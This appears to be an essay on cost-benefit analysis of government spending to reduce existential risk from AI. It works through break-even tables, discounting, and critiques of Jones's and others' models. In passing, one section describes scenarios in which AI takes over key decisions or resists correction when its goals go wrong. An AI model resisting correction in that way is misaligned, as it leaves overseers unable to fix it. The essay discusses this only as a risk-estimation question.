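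Governments count a future sum as worth less than the same sum today, and discounting in this sense has nothing to do with doubt. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a guide from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses the same 7 per cent rate. At that rate, a cost of $200 million next year counts as $187 million now, and a sum ten years away loses about half its value.

The benefit exceeds the cost by about 60 per cent, and most of the other assumptions are unfavourable to the programme. The $7 million VSL was the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021. The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion before rounding up, and Shulman and Thornley count them all at the start. With assumptions they consider more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefit is more than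 20 times the cost. They calculate that about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, so the result does not depend on concern for future generations.

The margin is narrower under an informal threshold from health research. American analysts often cite $50,000 for a year of healthy life, a convention from the 1990s. Shulman and Thornley raise this to $100,000 to account for inflation and growth, which puts the benefit at $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, although they believe that many of its parts would still pass.

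The 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk matters more than any of this, and Shulman and Thornley assert it without deriving it. They write that a full defence would need more detail than they have room for, and instead ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds. These worlds share everything we know about our own and differ in everything we are unsure of, with each possibility appearing as often as the evidence warrants. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this a low bar. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand, but it gives a reader who doubted the number no new reason to accept it.

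The number also depends on the probabilities in dispute. Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of the risk. A sceptic who puts the total at 0.05 per cent a decade cannot accept that any programme would cut it by 0.1 points, because that is twice the risk she thinks exists.

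### The AI share of the programme

The itemised budget allocates "up to" $10 billion of the $400 billion to AI safety and governance. About $300 billion is for biosecurity, including a national network to monitor water for unfamiliar pathogens, and $10 billion is for nuclear measures. A package can pass the test while one of its parts fails, so the overall result is almost no evidence of whether a part that makes up 3 per cent of the cost would pass on its own.

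The biosecurity part also has a justification that AI safety lacks. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics of about that severity have occurred roughly once a century, so this argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. A treasury that distrusts all such forecasts could therefore fund nine-tenths of the programme and leave out AI safety.

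The AI part of the budget has to break even by itself, which is easier because it costs little. If cutting the risk by 1 in 1,000 is worth $646 billion, cutting it by about 1.5 in 100,000 is worth $10 billion. Ord's estimate of 10 per cent a century is about 1 per cent a decade, so $10 billion would only have to remove one part in 700 of the risk from AI. On the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, about 0.05 per cent a decade, it would have to remove 1.7 per cent. Neither figure is absurd, but nobody has shown that $10 billion would achieve the second.

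### A break-even table for the United States

Rearranging the spending test gives the break-even probability directly:

**break-even probability = cost ÷ (relative risk reduction × value of the lives at stake).**

Extinction would kill all 330 million Americans. At $7 million each, their lives are worth $2.31 quadrillion, or about $1.17 quadrillion after ten years of discounting at 7 per cent. On these assumptions, that is the most the United States should pay to avert certain extinction at the end of the decade. A programme that removes 1 per cent of the risk would be worth $11.7 trillion if extinction were otherwise certain. Spending $10 million a year for ten years costs $100 million, so that budget breaks even when the chance of extinction over the decade is $100 million divided by $11.7 trillion, or about 1 in 120,000.

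| Annual budget for ten years | Break-even if it removes 1% of the risk | Break-even if it removes 0.1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 120 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 120 | 1 in 12 |
| 1% of GDP ($310 billion) | 26% | Never |

The two relative risk reductions are illustrative, and readers who find 0.01 per cent more realistic can multiply the last column by ten. The table also applies the same reduction to every budget, although a larger budget should remove more of the risk. If $10 million a year removes 0.5 per cent of the risk and $100 million removes 1 per cent, the extra $90 million removes only another 0.5 per cent. It then breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 6,500, which is higher than the table's 1 in 12,000 for the full $100 million.

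The probabilities in the table are for the death of everyone. An official who starts with a forecast of a smaller catastrophe has to multiply its probability by the share of Americans she expects to die. The LEAP experts' forecast for slow progress works out at about 0.3 per cent a decade, but it covers any event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If exactly a tenth died, the equivalent probability in the table would be 0.03 per cent, or about 1 in 3,300.

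Less cautious official figures would lower every break-even probability. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a VSL of $14.2 million, about twice the one in the table. The discount rate is partly a political choice. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office revised its instructions for cost-benefit analysis in 2023, then withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which has agencies use both 3 and 7 per cent. With the current VSL and the 3 per cent rate, the lives are worth about three times as much, so each budget breaks even at about a third of the probability shown.

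Smaller countries need a higher probability of catastrophe to break even, because each treasury pays the whole cost of its programme and counts only the benefit to its own residents. Britain has about 69 million people and values preventing a death at roughly £2 million. With the same discounting, AISI's £60 million a year breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 1,200 if it removes 1 per cent of the world's risk. That is a hundred times the probability at which CAISI's $10 million breaks even. If the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 2,000 a decade is right, AISI would have to remove nearly 2 per cent of the risk to justify its current budget. Sharing costs between countries would help. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could gain by splitting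 the bill.

### How much doubt each budget survives

The same arithmetic gives the largest budget that a discounted probability justifies. The next table converts the tournament's median forecasts of extinction by 2100 to probabilities per decade, assuming constant risk, and divides them by 10, 100 and 1,000.

| Discount for doubt | AI experts (0.4% a decade), 1% of risk removed | AI experts, 0.1% removed | Superforecasters (0.05% a decade), 1% removed | Superforecasters, 0.1% removed |
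|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.7 billion | $470 million | $590 million | $59 million |
| 10 times | $470 million | $47 million | $59 million | $5.9 million |
| 100 times | $47 million | $4.7 million | $5.9 million | $0.6 million |
| 1,000 times | $4.7 million | $0.5 million | $0.6 million | $0.06 million |

If the spending removes 1 per cent of the risk, the annual budget justified after a tenfold discount is $59 million on the superforecasters' figure and $470 million on the experts', or six and 47 times what CAISI receives. After a hundredfold discount, the experts' figure still justifies nearly five times CAISI's budget, but the superforecasters' justifies only about half of it. After a thousandfold discount, neither figure justifies CAISI's budget. A budget of $100 million a year breaks even at a 47-fold discount on the experts' figure and a sixfold discount on the superforecasters'.

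So critics of small budgets are right that a case for spending much more can survive heavy discounting, but wrong if they think it survives a discount of any size. Using the better official figures would triple every amount in the table. The superforecasters' figure would then still support about $18 million a year after a hundredfold discount. The experts' figure would support about $14 million after a thousandfold discount, which is hardly an argument for a far larger institute. The superforecasters' figure least needs a large discount, but their medians for 2030 to 2050 imply a probability of only about 0.015 per cent a decade. That would cut the budgets in their columns by about 70 per cent unless the research also made later decades safer.

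Whether a larger budget breaks even can depend on whether the official uses the mean or the median of her estimate. The official who shrank the experts' 3 per cent towards a prior of 1 in 100,000 got a mean of 0.04 per cent by 2100 and a median of 0.005 per cent. If a programme removes 1 per cent of the risk, the mean justifies spending about $60 million a year, six times CAISI's present budget, while the median justifies about $7.5 million, which would be a cut. The break-even test uses the mean, so the larger figure is the right one, provided that she really holds the beliefs she wrote down.

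### Why a share of GDP needs a stronger argument

Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million a year to $100 million would be a tenfold increase for the agency but a trivial addition to federal spending. If the risk is 0.4 per cent a decade, as the experts estimate, spending $100 million a year breaks even if it removes one part in 4,700 of that risk. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05 per cent, it has to remove about one part in 600. Even an advocate who is vague about how safety research works can plausibly argue that it would achieve that much.

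Spending 1 per cent of GDP to remove 1 per cent of the risk breaks even only if the chance of extinction within ten years is at least 26 per cent. Even the concerned participants in the tournament's sequel implied only about 2.8 per cent a decade. At the experts' 0.4 per cent, the programme would have to remove two-thirds of the risk to break even, or a little over a fifth with the higher VSL and lower discount rate. At the superforecasters' 0.05 per cent, it would not break even with either set of figures, even if it removed the risk completely.

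A budget of that size also has diminishing returns, which Shulman and Thornley illustrate with pathogens. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The risk is then 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point, because the first has already halved the risk. AI safety measures probably overlap in the same way. A government would also fund the best measures first, so the relative risk reduction should grow more slowly than the budget.

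Governments must also fund protection against other threats from the same money. Several programmes that each cost 1 per cent of GDP might all pass the test separately and still be too expensive together, because each one makes the country poorer and leaves people less willing to pay for the next. This hardly matters at $100 million a year, so an official can assess AI spending of that size without first ranking every other danger. Larger estimates of the right budget therefore need a model of what large sums would achieve, as well as a break-even probability.

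### Is this Pascal's wager?

Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in some arguments about AI. The reasoning is that if extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents every life, "physical or simulated", that might ever exist, then preventing it should always be everyone's top priority.

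Doubt cannot change the conclusion of Pascal's argument, even for a near-atheist, because a small fraction of an infinite expected value is still infinite. The economist William Nordhaus raised a similar problem with a theorem by Martin Weitzman, who had argued that uncertainty about extreme warming could make the expected loss from climate change unlimited. According to the economics website Econlib, Nordhaus objected that the theorem implies the world would spend $10 trillion to prevent a one-in-100-billion chance of disaster.

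The spending test has no such feature, because the stakes are limited to the lives of Americans alive today. Halving the probability halves the budget. On the figures above, averting a one-in-100-billion chance of extinction is worth about $12,000 to the United States, and averting a one-in-a-quadrillion chance is worth about a dollar. The test therefore doesn't require a special rule to keep tiny probabilities from dominating the budget.

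Shulman and Thornley share much of Narayanan and Kapoor's worry. They argue that a policy based on the value of all possible future people would in principle require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. Governments might have to pay researchers to abandon slightly dangerous technologies, or keep colonies of people permanently isolated underground, ready to rebuild civilisation. They think no democracy would keep such a policy, and they would count the distant future only as far as citizens are willing to pay for it. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, for example, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for survivors.

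A weaker form of the objection still holds. Averting a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth about $1.2 billion, but no experiment could distinguish a programme that achieves this from one that achieves nothing. A group that wanted a billion dollars would therefore only need to describe a frightening scenario and claim a one-in-a-million effect on it. This is a reason to demand evidence from whoever proposes the programme and to compare the proposal with other uses of the money, but it doesn't show that one-in-a-million effects are unimportant. The objection is also weaker for a danger that superforecasters put at about 1 in 2,000 per decade.

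### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Some philosophers would go further and treat any sufficiently small probability as zero. The idea is about three centuries old and began with a gambling puzzle. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The prize doubles each time its probability halves, so every possible ending adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. The French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, and such men did not worry about it. Under that rule, only the first 13 tosses count, and the game is worth $13.

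Bradley Monton, a recent defender of thresholds, argues that people usually justify maximising expected value by its long-run results, but that nobody lives long enough for gambles with tiny probabilities to average out. Someone who keeps accepting them will almost certainly lose a little each time for the rest of their life. A threshold also protects people from threats like the mugger's, in which the claimed stakes can grow faster than any reasonable person's doubts.

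Critics reply that small risks add up. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so an average American's chance of dying this way on a particular day is about 1 in 3 million. If she ignored risks below one in a million, she could decide every morning not to wear a seat belt, even though her risk over 80 years is about 1 per cent. She could apply the threshold to her whole life instead, but then the answer depends on how she groups her decisions. Similarly, a government could make the chance that safety research prevents a catastrophe as small as it liked by judging the research one month or one grant at a time.

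A sharp cut-off also produces strange choices near the line. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance just above it of saving 1,000 people is worth paying for, but a chance just below it of saving a billion is worth nothing. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that avoiding such choices creates other problems. In their argument, someone with a sure benefit is repeatedly offered a slightly smaller chance of a vastly greater one. Anyone who accepts every trade ends up preferring a minute chance of something enormous to a certain good, while anyone who refuses one turns down a huge improvement because of a tiny loss of probability. The only alternative is to deny that if each option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Hayden Wilkinson defends preferring the minute chance, so philosophers do not even agree that Pascal's kind of conclusion is a mistake.

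Whether a probability threshold rules out AI safety budgets depends largely on where it lies and which probability it applies to. Monton's threshold is far below one in a trillion and would exclude nothing in the tables. Buffon's is high enough to weaken the case for spending. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 2,000 a decade is above it, but a tenfold discount lowers that to 1 in 20,000, which is below it. The threshold could instead apply to the chance that the programme prevents extinction. If the programme removes 1 per cent of the risk, that chance falls below Buffon's threshold even on the experts' undiscounted estimate, because it is only 1 in 25,000.

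The same rule, applied to each person's risk, would rule out much ordinary safety policy. A measure that prevented a tenth of American road deaths would lower an average person's annual risk by about 1 in 80,000. A defender of Buffon's threshold can answer that the government isn't gambling on road safety, since the measure would almost certainly save about 4,000 people a year across the whole population, whereas AI safety spending will most likely save nobody and has a small chance of saving everybody. Someone who cares about the chance of achieving anything at all may reasonably give weight to that difference. But governments also spend heavily against single large disasters. The Netherlands built the sea defences of its most populous region to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years, and in nearly every decade the top of those defences will make no difference to anyone. A given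 reduction in a citizen's chance of dying is also worth the same to her whether or not her neighbours would have died with her.

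## Checking the answer against models of optimal spending

An official can use a break-even probability to judge whether a given budget is worth its cost, but to find the best budget she also needs to know how much the risk falls as spending rises. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes a particular relation between spending and risk and concludes that the United States should in most cases spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI. Some readers took this as evidence of a vast shortfall. One online post about the paper is titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), which means a factor of more than 1,000.

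### The choice between consumption and safety

In Jones's model, one person stands for the whole population. For a period of several years she divides her income between consumption and "mitigation", which covers anything that lowers the risk. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or stops being a threat. If she survives, she lives out her remaining years and spends nothing more on safety. She does best by raising mitigation until the last dollar costs her as much in present enjoyment as it gains her in expected future life. In symbols, she chooses the amount *x* at which

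**u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V.**

Here u′(c) is the benefit of one more dollar of consumption, −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar of mitigation lowers the probability of extinction, and *V* is the value of life after the danger has passed, discounted to the present.

The second of these terms is the hard one, and Jones settles it by assumption:

**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax).**

Without any mitigation, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and *a* determines how quickly spending reduces the risk. Because *a* is hard to judge intuitively, Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the reducible risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove. In the baseline case, half the risk is reducible, and spending a year's GDP removes half of that reducible risk. In the example from Jones's August 2025 slides, this lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

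| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without mitigation, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Fraction of the risk that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of the reducible risk that a year's GDP removes, ξ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life | 180 years' consumption ($10 million) | 90 to 270 years' consumption |
| Length of the danger period | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
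| Relative risk aversion, θ | 2 | Fixed |
| Annual discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

A risk aversion of 2 means that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, which lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. Discounting reduces it further, to about 122 years' consumption.

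The support for these numbers varies widely. The value of life comes from government practice, and the 1 per cent risk is a deliberately low reading of the surveys. Jones offers no evidence for φ and ξ, which describe what money can achieve, and instead tries a wide range of values for each.

### What the model recommends

At the baseline values, the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is half as large, the best budget is 8.3 per cent. Jones defends budgets this large by comparison with COVID-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Changing the other assumptions one at a time gives budgets from 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk to 29.5 per cent if the person also cares about one future generation as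 large as the present one.

To allow for uncertainty about several parameters at once, Jones drew 10 million combinations of values from the ranges in the table and found the best budget for each. The mean was 8.1 per cent of GDP. The best budget was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the runs, and zero in 33.1 per cent. When the risk was allowed to range up to 10 per cent, the mean rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8 per cent.

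The simulation figures come from a March 2025 draft, and the August slides repeat them. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches, also gives a mean of slightly more than 8 per cent and zero spending in about a third of cases. The abstract of the chapter Jones published later in 2026 keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most of the scenarios.

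The mean of 8.1 per cent is an average of the budgets that would be best if one knew which case was true. An official who doesn't know has to choose a single budget for all of them, and the best choice need not be the average. The share of zeros is no better a guide by itself, because it depends on how likely Jones assumed each risk to be. Jones treated every risk between 0 and 2 per cent as equally likely, so only one run in forty had a risk at or below the superforecasters' estimate of about 0.05 per cent a decade. Someone who took the superforecasters seriously would have made such low risks much more common.

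### When the best budget is zero

The model recommends spending nothing if even the first dollar of mitigation is worth less than a dollar of consumption. The curve is steepest at the start, where each unit of spending lowers the risk by *a*φδ₀. The best budget is therefore zero if

**a × φ × δ₀ × V < 1.**

At the baseline, *a* is 6.93, φ is 0.5 and *V* is 122. The product is below 1 whenever the risk is below 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or about 0.24 per cent. Jones uses a rounder approximation for *a*, which gives a threshold of 0.33 per cent, and says a risk of 0.1 per cent would call for no spending.

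The AI experts' median in the tournament, 0.4 per cent a decade, is a little above this line, and the superforecasters' 0.05 per cent is far below it. An official who halved the experts' figure would get a recommended budget of zero. Without that discount, the model's recommended budget is 5.9 per cent of GDP, or about $1.8 trillion a year. (The answer depends only on φ multiplied by δ₀, so half of a 0.4 per cent risk is equivalent to a fifth of a 1 per cent risk, for which Jones gives the figure.) A model whose recommendation rises from nothing to $1.8 trillion because a survey median doubled is a poor guide to the budget of a testing institute.

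So a paper that advocates cite for very large budgets also supports a sceptic who accepts the superforecasters' number. Jones told Gilson that the right sum is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and that even a 1 per cent probability would justify action on a large economic scale. Both statements fit the model if the probability is 1 per cent, but neither follows from it at 0.05 per cent.

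### A mismatch of years and decades

The recommended budgets have a more basic problem. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, or about $136,000 per person, and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. But Jones correctly calculates that removing the *whole* of a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 per person at a VSL of $10 million. The supposedly best programme therefore costs more than eliminating the risk would be worth, and it leaves two-thirds of the risk in place.

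The statement in the August slides leads to the same conclusion. Removing a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000, so lowering it to 0.75 per cent is worth a quarter of that, or $25,000, compared with a year's GDP of about $86,000 per person.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending against income over the whole ten-year period, so a year's GDP counts as 0.1, but it measures the value of life in years of consumption. In ten-year units, 122 years' consumption is 12.2, so the model overstates the benefit of each dollar tenfold. The equations reproduce the published 15.8 per cent if *V* is 122 and give zero if *V* is 12.2.

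When the units match, the first dollar spent on mitigation buys about 42 cents' worth of safety at the baseline. The risk below which the best budget is zero rises from 0.24 to about 2.4 per cent a decade, which is above Jones's baseline and far above both tournament medians. Spending nothing would be best in more than four-fifths of the simulated cases, instead of a third.

Jones's opening argument still holds. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk to everyone's life is worth about $100,000 per person, which is between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP a year when spread over twenty years. But that figure is for removing all the risk, and the model was meant to calculate how much to spend on removing some of it. Until someone reworks the calculation, the model's percentages are not evidence for spending a share of GDP on AI safety.

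### What the first billion would have to do

A sceptic should hesitate before adopting the corrected model, because its optimal spending is zero almost entirely due to its assumption about how effectively spending reduces risk. Spending $1 billion a year for ten years would use about a three-thousandth of one year's American GDP. On Jones's curve, that spending removes roughly 0.02 per cent of the reducible risk, or 0.01 per cent of the total. CAISI's $10 million a year removes about a millionth of the total. If safety spending can do no more than this, small budgets are justified at any probability of catastrophe in the surveys.

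The curve's shape matters as much as its level. Jones set the shape by asking what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve, so returns diminish very slowly. After the first trillion dollars, the next dollar still achieves 98 per cent of what the first one did. The model leaves out cheap and unusually valuable early projects, such as finding out whether a new system can help someone build a weapon. A government would presumably fund such projects first, and its early dollars would then achieve much more than the ten-trillionth.

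In a rough calculation at the start of the same paper, Jones makes the far more optimistic assumption that spending 1 per cent more on mitigation would lower the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its value. On the curve, if the country were spending $1 billion a year, spending 1 per cent more would lower the risk by about 0.0001 per cent. The two assumptions differ by a factor of about ninety, and neither is supported by data.

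Asteroid defence suggests that the first billions spent on a risk can reduce it far more than Jones's curve implies. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones, estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defence between 2015 and 2024. In 2022 a NASA mission called DART struck a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier guesses that the effort has permanently halved the risk of a devastating impact, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. On Jones's curve, halving the reducible part of the risk from AI takes ten thousand times as much money. On Chevalier's figures, the asteroid programme cost about $0.75 million for each expected American life saved, a tenth of the value Jones places on a life, so it was well worth its cost and probably should have been larger.

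AI safety is unlikely to be so cheap. Chevalier points out that the technology for deflecting asteroids is much better defined than any for reducing the risk from AI. An asteroid also follows known physics and does not become harder to deflect each year, whereas safety researchers study systems that keep changing. The comparison shows only that one cannot infer the effect of the first few billion dollars from a guess about the effect of $31 trillion.

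The table shows how much depends on this. Its last column replaces Jones's curve with one in which the reduction in risk grows with the square root of spending, so quadrupling a budget doubles its effect. Both curves pass through the same point, where spending a year's GDP removes half of the reducible risk. All other assumptions match the baseline, and the last two columns use matching units.

| Extinction risk over ten years | Jones's answer, yearly | Same curve, matching units | Square-root curve, matching units |
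|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP ($4.9 trillion) | Zero | $72 billion |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP ($2.6 trillion) | Zero | $18 billion |
| 0.4% (AI experts) | 5.9% of GDP ($1.8 trillion) | Zero | $12 billion |
| 0.1% | Zero | Zero | $700 million |
| 0.05% (superforecasters) | Zero | Zero | $180 million |

The square-root curve is no better supported by evidence than the exponential one, though diminishing returns of roughly this kind are common in research. Under the square-root curve, optimal spending is never exactly zero, because the first dollar is always extremely effective. At the superforecasters' estimate, optimal spending is eighteen times CAISI's budget. Spending that much would remove about 0.2 per cent of the risk, which is within the range used for illustration in the break-even table.

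The last column also shows that doubt about the probability matters more when returns diminish. Halving the estimated probability cuts the best budget to a quarter, and dividing it by ten cuts the budget to a hundredth. If an official discounted the superforecasters' figure tenfold, the best budget under the square-root curve would be about $1.8 million a year, less than CAISI already has. A larger budget might still break even overall at that probability, but its last dollars would not be worth spending.

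### The price of complete safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set aside the problem of effectiveness and ask how much a benevolent planner would pay to reduce the probability of catastrophe to zero. They conclude that even a low probability justifies substantial investment in safety research. They also divide the path to catastrophe into four questions: whether AI that can do all human work arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions, whether its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and, if not, whether it resists correction when its goals later go wrong.

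Suppose that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, that the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, and that AI raises growth to 5 per cent. Under their welfare formula, the planner would permanently give up about 12 per cent of consumption to remove a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, she would give up about 19 per cent, because survivors would have more to look forward to.

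These figures are the willingness to pay for a programme that would eliminate the risk. A programme that removed 1 per cent of the same risk would be worth about a hundredth as much, or 0.12 per cent of consumption in the slower-growth case. No programme is known to eliminate the risk, so the willingness to pay for one is an upper limit on the budget and cannot show that current spending is too low. To show that, Growiec and Prettner also need to assume that more money would buy a worthwhile reduction in risk, and their model does not include this assumption.

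Their prices also depend on an unusually high value of life. The results in their tables correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value in the model, perhaps because they counted consumption in dollars. With the welfare function above, this makes a year of life worth about 11 years' consumption, more than twice the 4.5 years' consumption that Jones's figures imply. With the higher risk aversion that they call empirically reasonable, a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, far above any value regulators use. This helps explain why their planner becomes so cautious. In exchange for 30 per cent growth, she would accept a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction under the first welfare function, but only about 0.28 per cent under the one with higher risk aversion.

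### Several catastrophes at once

A government that decided to spend several per cent of GDP on AI safety would have to consider other large projects too. Martin and Pindyck (2015) prove in *Averting Catastrophes* that the usual rule of funding every project whose benefit exceeds its cost can fail when projects are large relative to the economy.

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date unless someone averts them. Each would halve consumption, and averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and at that date. If the other catastrophe is still going to happen, averting either one is worth 40 per cent of consumption, so each passes a cost-benefit test. But averting both is worth 60 per cent, not 80. Once society has paid to avert the first, it is poorer now, so it feels further sacrifices more. It will also be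 richer in the future than it would have been, so extra consumption then is worth less. Averting the second is therefore worth only 33 per cent of what is left, which is less than the 35 per cent it costs. On their welfare scale, where higher is better, averting neither scores −5, averting both −4.73, and averting exactly one −4.62.

Choosing the worst threat first and then working down the list can fail too. Martin and Pindyck construct a case with three catastrophes in which the first has by far the best ratio of benefit to cost. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, but when it can avert more than one, the best plan is to avert only the second and third.

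The interaction can also raise the value of acting. In the first example, averting a catastrophe would be worth 33 per cent of consumption if it were the sole threat, but 40 per cent when the other threat is present, because saved consumption matters more when people are poorer. Extinction doesn't fit this pattern well, since preventing AI from killing everyone is worth slightly less if a pandemic may do so anyway. Jones notes that discounting the future a little more can account for such other dangers, and that they hardly change the answer if they are small.

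This theorem limits what one can conclude from any estimate in the trillions, including Jones's. It does not support present budgets, because Martin and Pindyck say the ordinary rule still holds for a few projects that are very small relative to the economy.

### Whether money lowers the risk

Both the best budget and the break-even probability therefore depend on how much risk a given sum removes. There is less evidence on this than on the probability of catastrophe, which forecasters have at least been surveyed about. A commenter on the post about Jones's paper asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar, and argued that reducing AI risk is hard in practice.

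No government could soon spend one per cent of American GDP, or $310 billion a year, on AI safety research without paying mostly for people who had never done any. If a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing power, an annual budget of $100 million pays for 200 researchers and $1 billion pays for 2,000. One per cent of GDP would pay for 620,000, more than thirty times the number of AI authors whom the AI Impacts survey reached. Some of the money could instead go on computers, secure facilities or defences against engineered diseases.

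Even $100 million would take time to use well, because CAISI has difficulty recruiting. Asteroid defence also started slowly. According to Chevalier, Congress told NASA in 2005 to find nearly all large nearby asteroids by 2020 but at first provided little money, serious work on deflection began only in 2015, and the successful test came seven years later. A tenfold increase for CAISI would probably achieve less in its first year than in its fifth, which is a reason both to phase in an increase and to start before the danger is obvious.

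Public money has produced some visible results, such as AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5. Such a test provides useful information, but it lowers the risk only if it leads somebody to change a model, delay a release or tighten a safeguard when they would not have done so anyway. Observers can count the tests and the changes that follow, but not the catastrophes prevented, so even a very successful institute could not directly prove its value. The asteroid programme has the same problem, although its engineers can use physics to predict what a given push will do.

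*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents one of the most detailed early formal models of safety research. It describes a single company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer, during 18 months of very rapid progress. At first, 5 per cent goes to safety. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of their services and the company moves the freed computing power into safety research, mostly early on, the probability of losing control of AI falls from 75 to 51 per cent, a reduction of about a third. In a version where the probability starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent, a reduction of more than two-fifths.

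Those reductions are far larger than the ones in Jones's model, but they depend on an assumed, not measured, productivity of safety research. Gan chose it so that a year's pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, figures taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Assuming a lower productivity would give smaller reductions. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk. The model also includes strong diminishing returns, since half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

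The model still helps show which policies could be effective. Its gains come from redirecting a leading company's computers, which a government would do through regulation rather than grants. Lashkari's comments on Jones, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, put American investment in AI at about 1 per cent of GDP. A public budget of $1 billion a year would be a third of 1 per cent of that. Public money will add very little if it pays for more of what companies already do, but it could have a larger effect than its size suggests if it pays for work that companies have little reason to do, such as independent testing, or makes safety rules enforceable.

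Safety spending might also do harm. Research that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in one way but also more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up development. Lashkari observes that most proposed measures for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so a spending model that treats safety and progress as separate choices may be misleading. Gan finds that a company loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before knowing how safety research will turn out, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. Gan adds that an outsider would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research than to tell training from serving customers. A ministry that funds safety research therefore cannot always be sure whether it is paying for safety or capabilities.

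### Which doubt is the better defence

In the spending test, cutting the relative risk reduction tenfold lowers the expected benefit as much as cutting the probability of catastrophe tenfold. But doubts about the two are not equally strong arguments for a small budget.

The published probabilities put some limit on how low she can set the risk. Even the superforecasters, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, gave a figure that supports more than present American spending if the money works moderately well. To go much lower, she has to claim to know something they do not. She has no similar guide to how well the money works. The break-even table's more generous column assumes that $10 million a year removes 1 per cent of the risk, while Jones's curve implies about a nine-thousandth of that, and no panel of forecasters with a good record has said which is closer.

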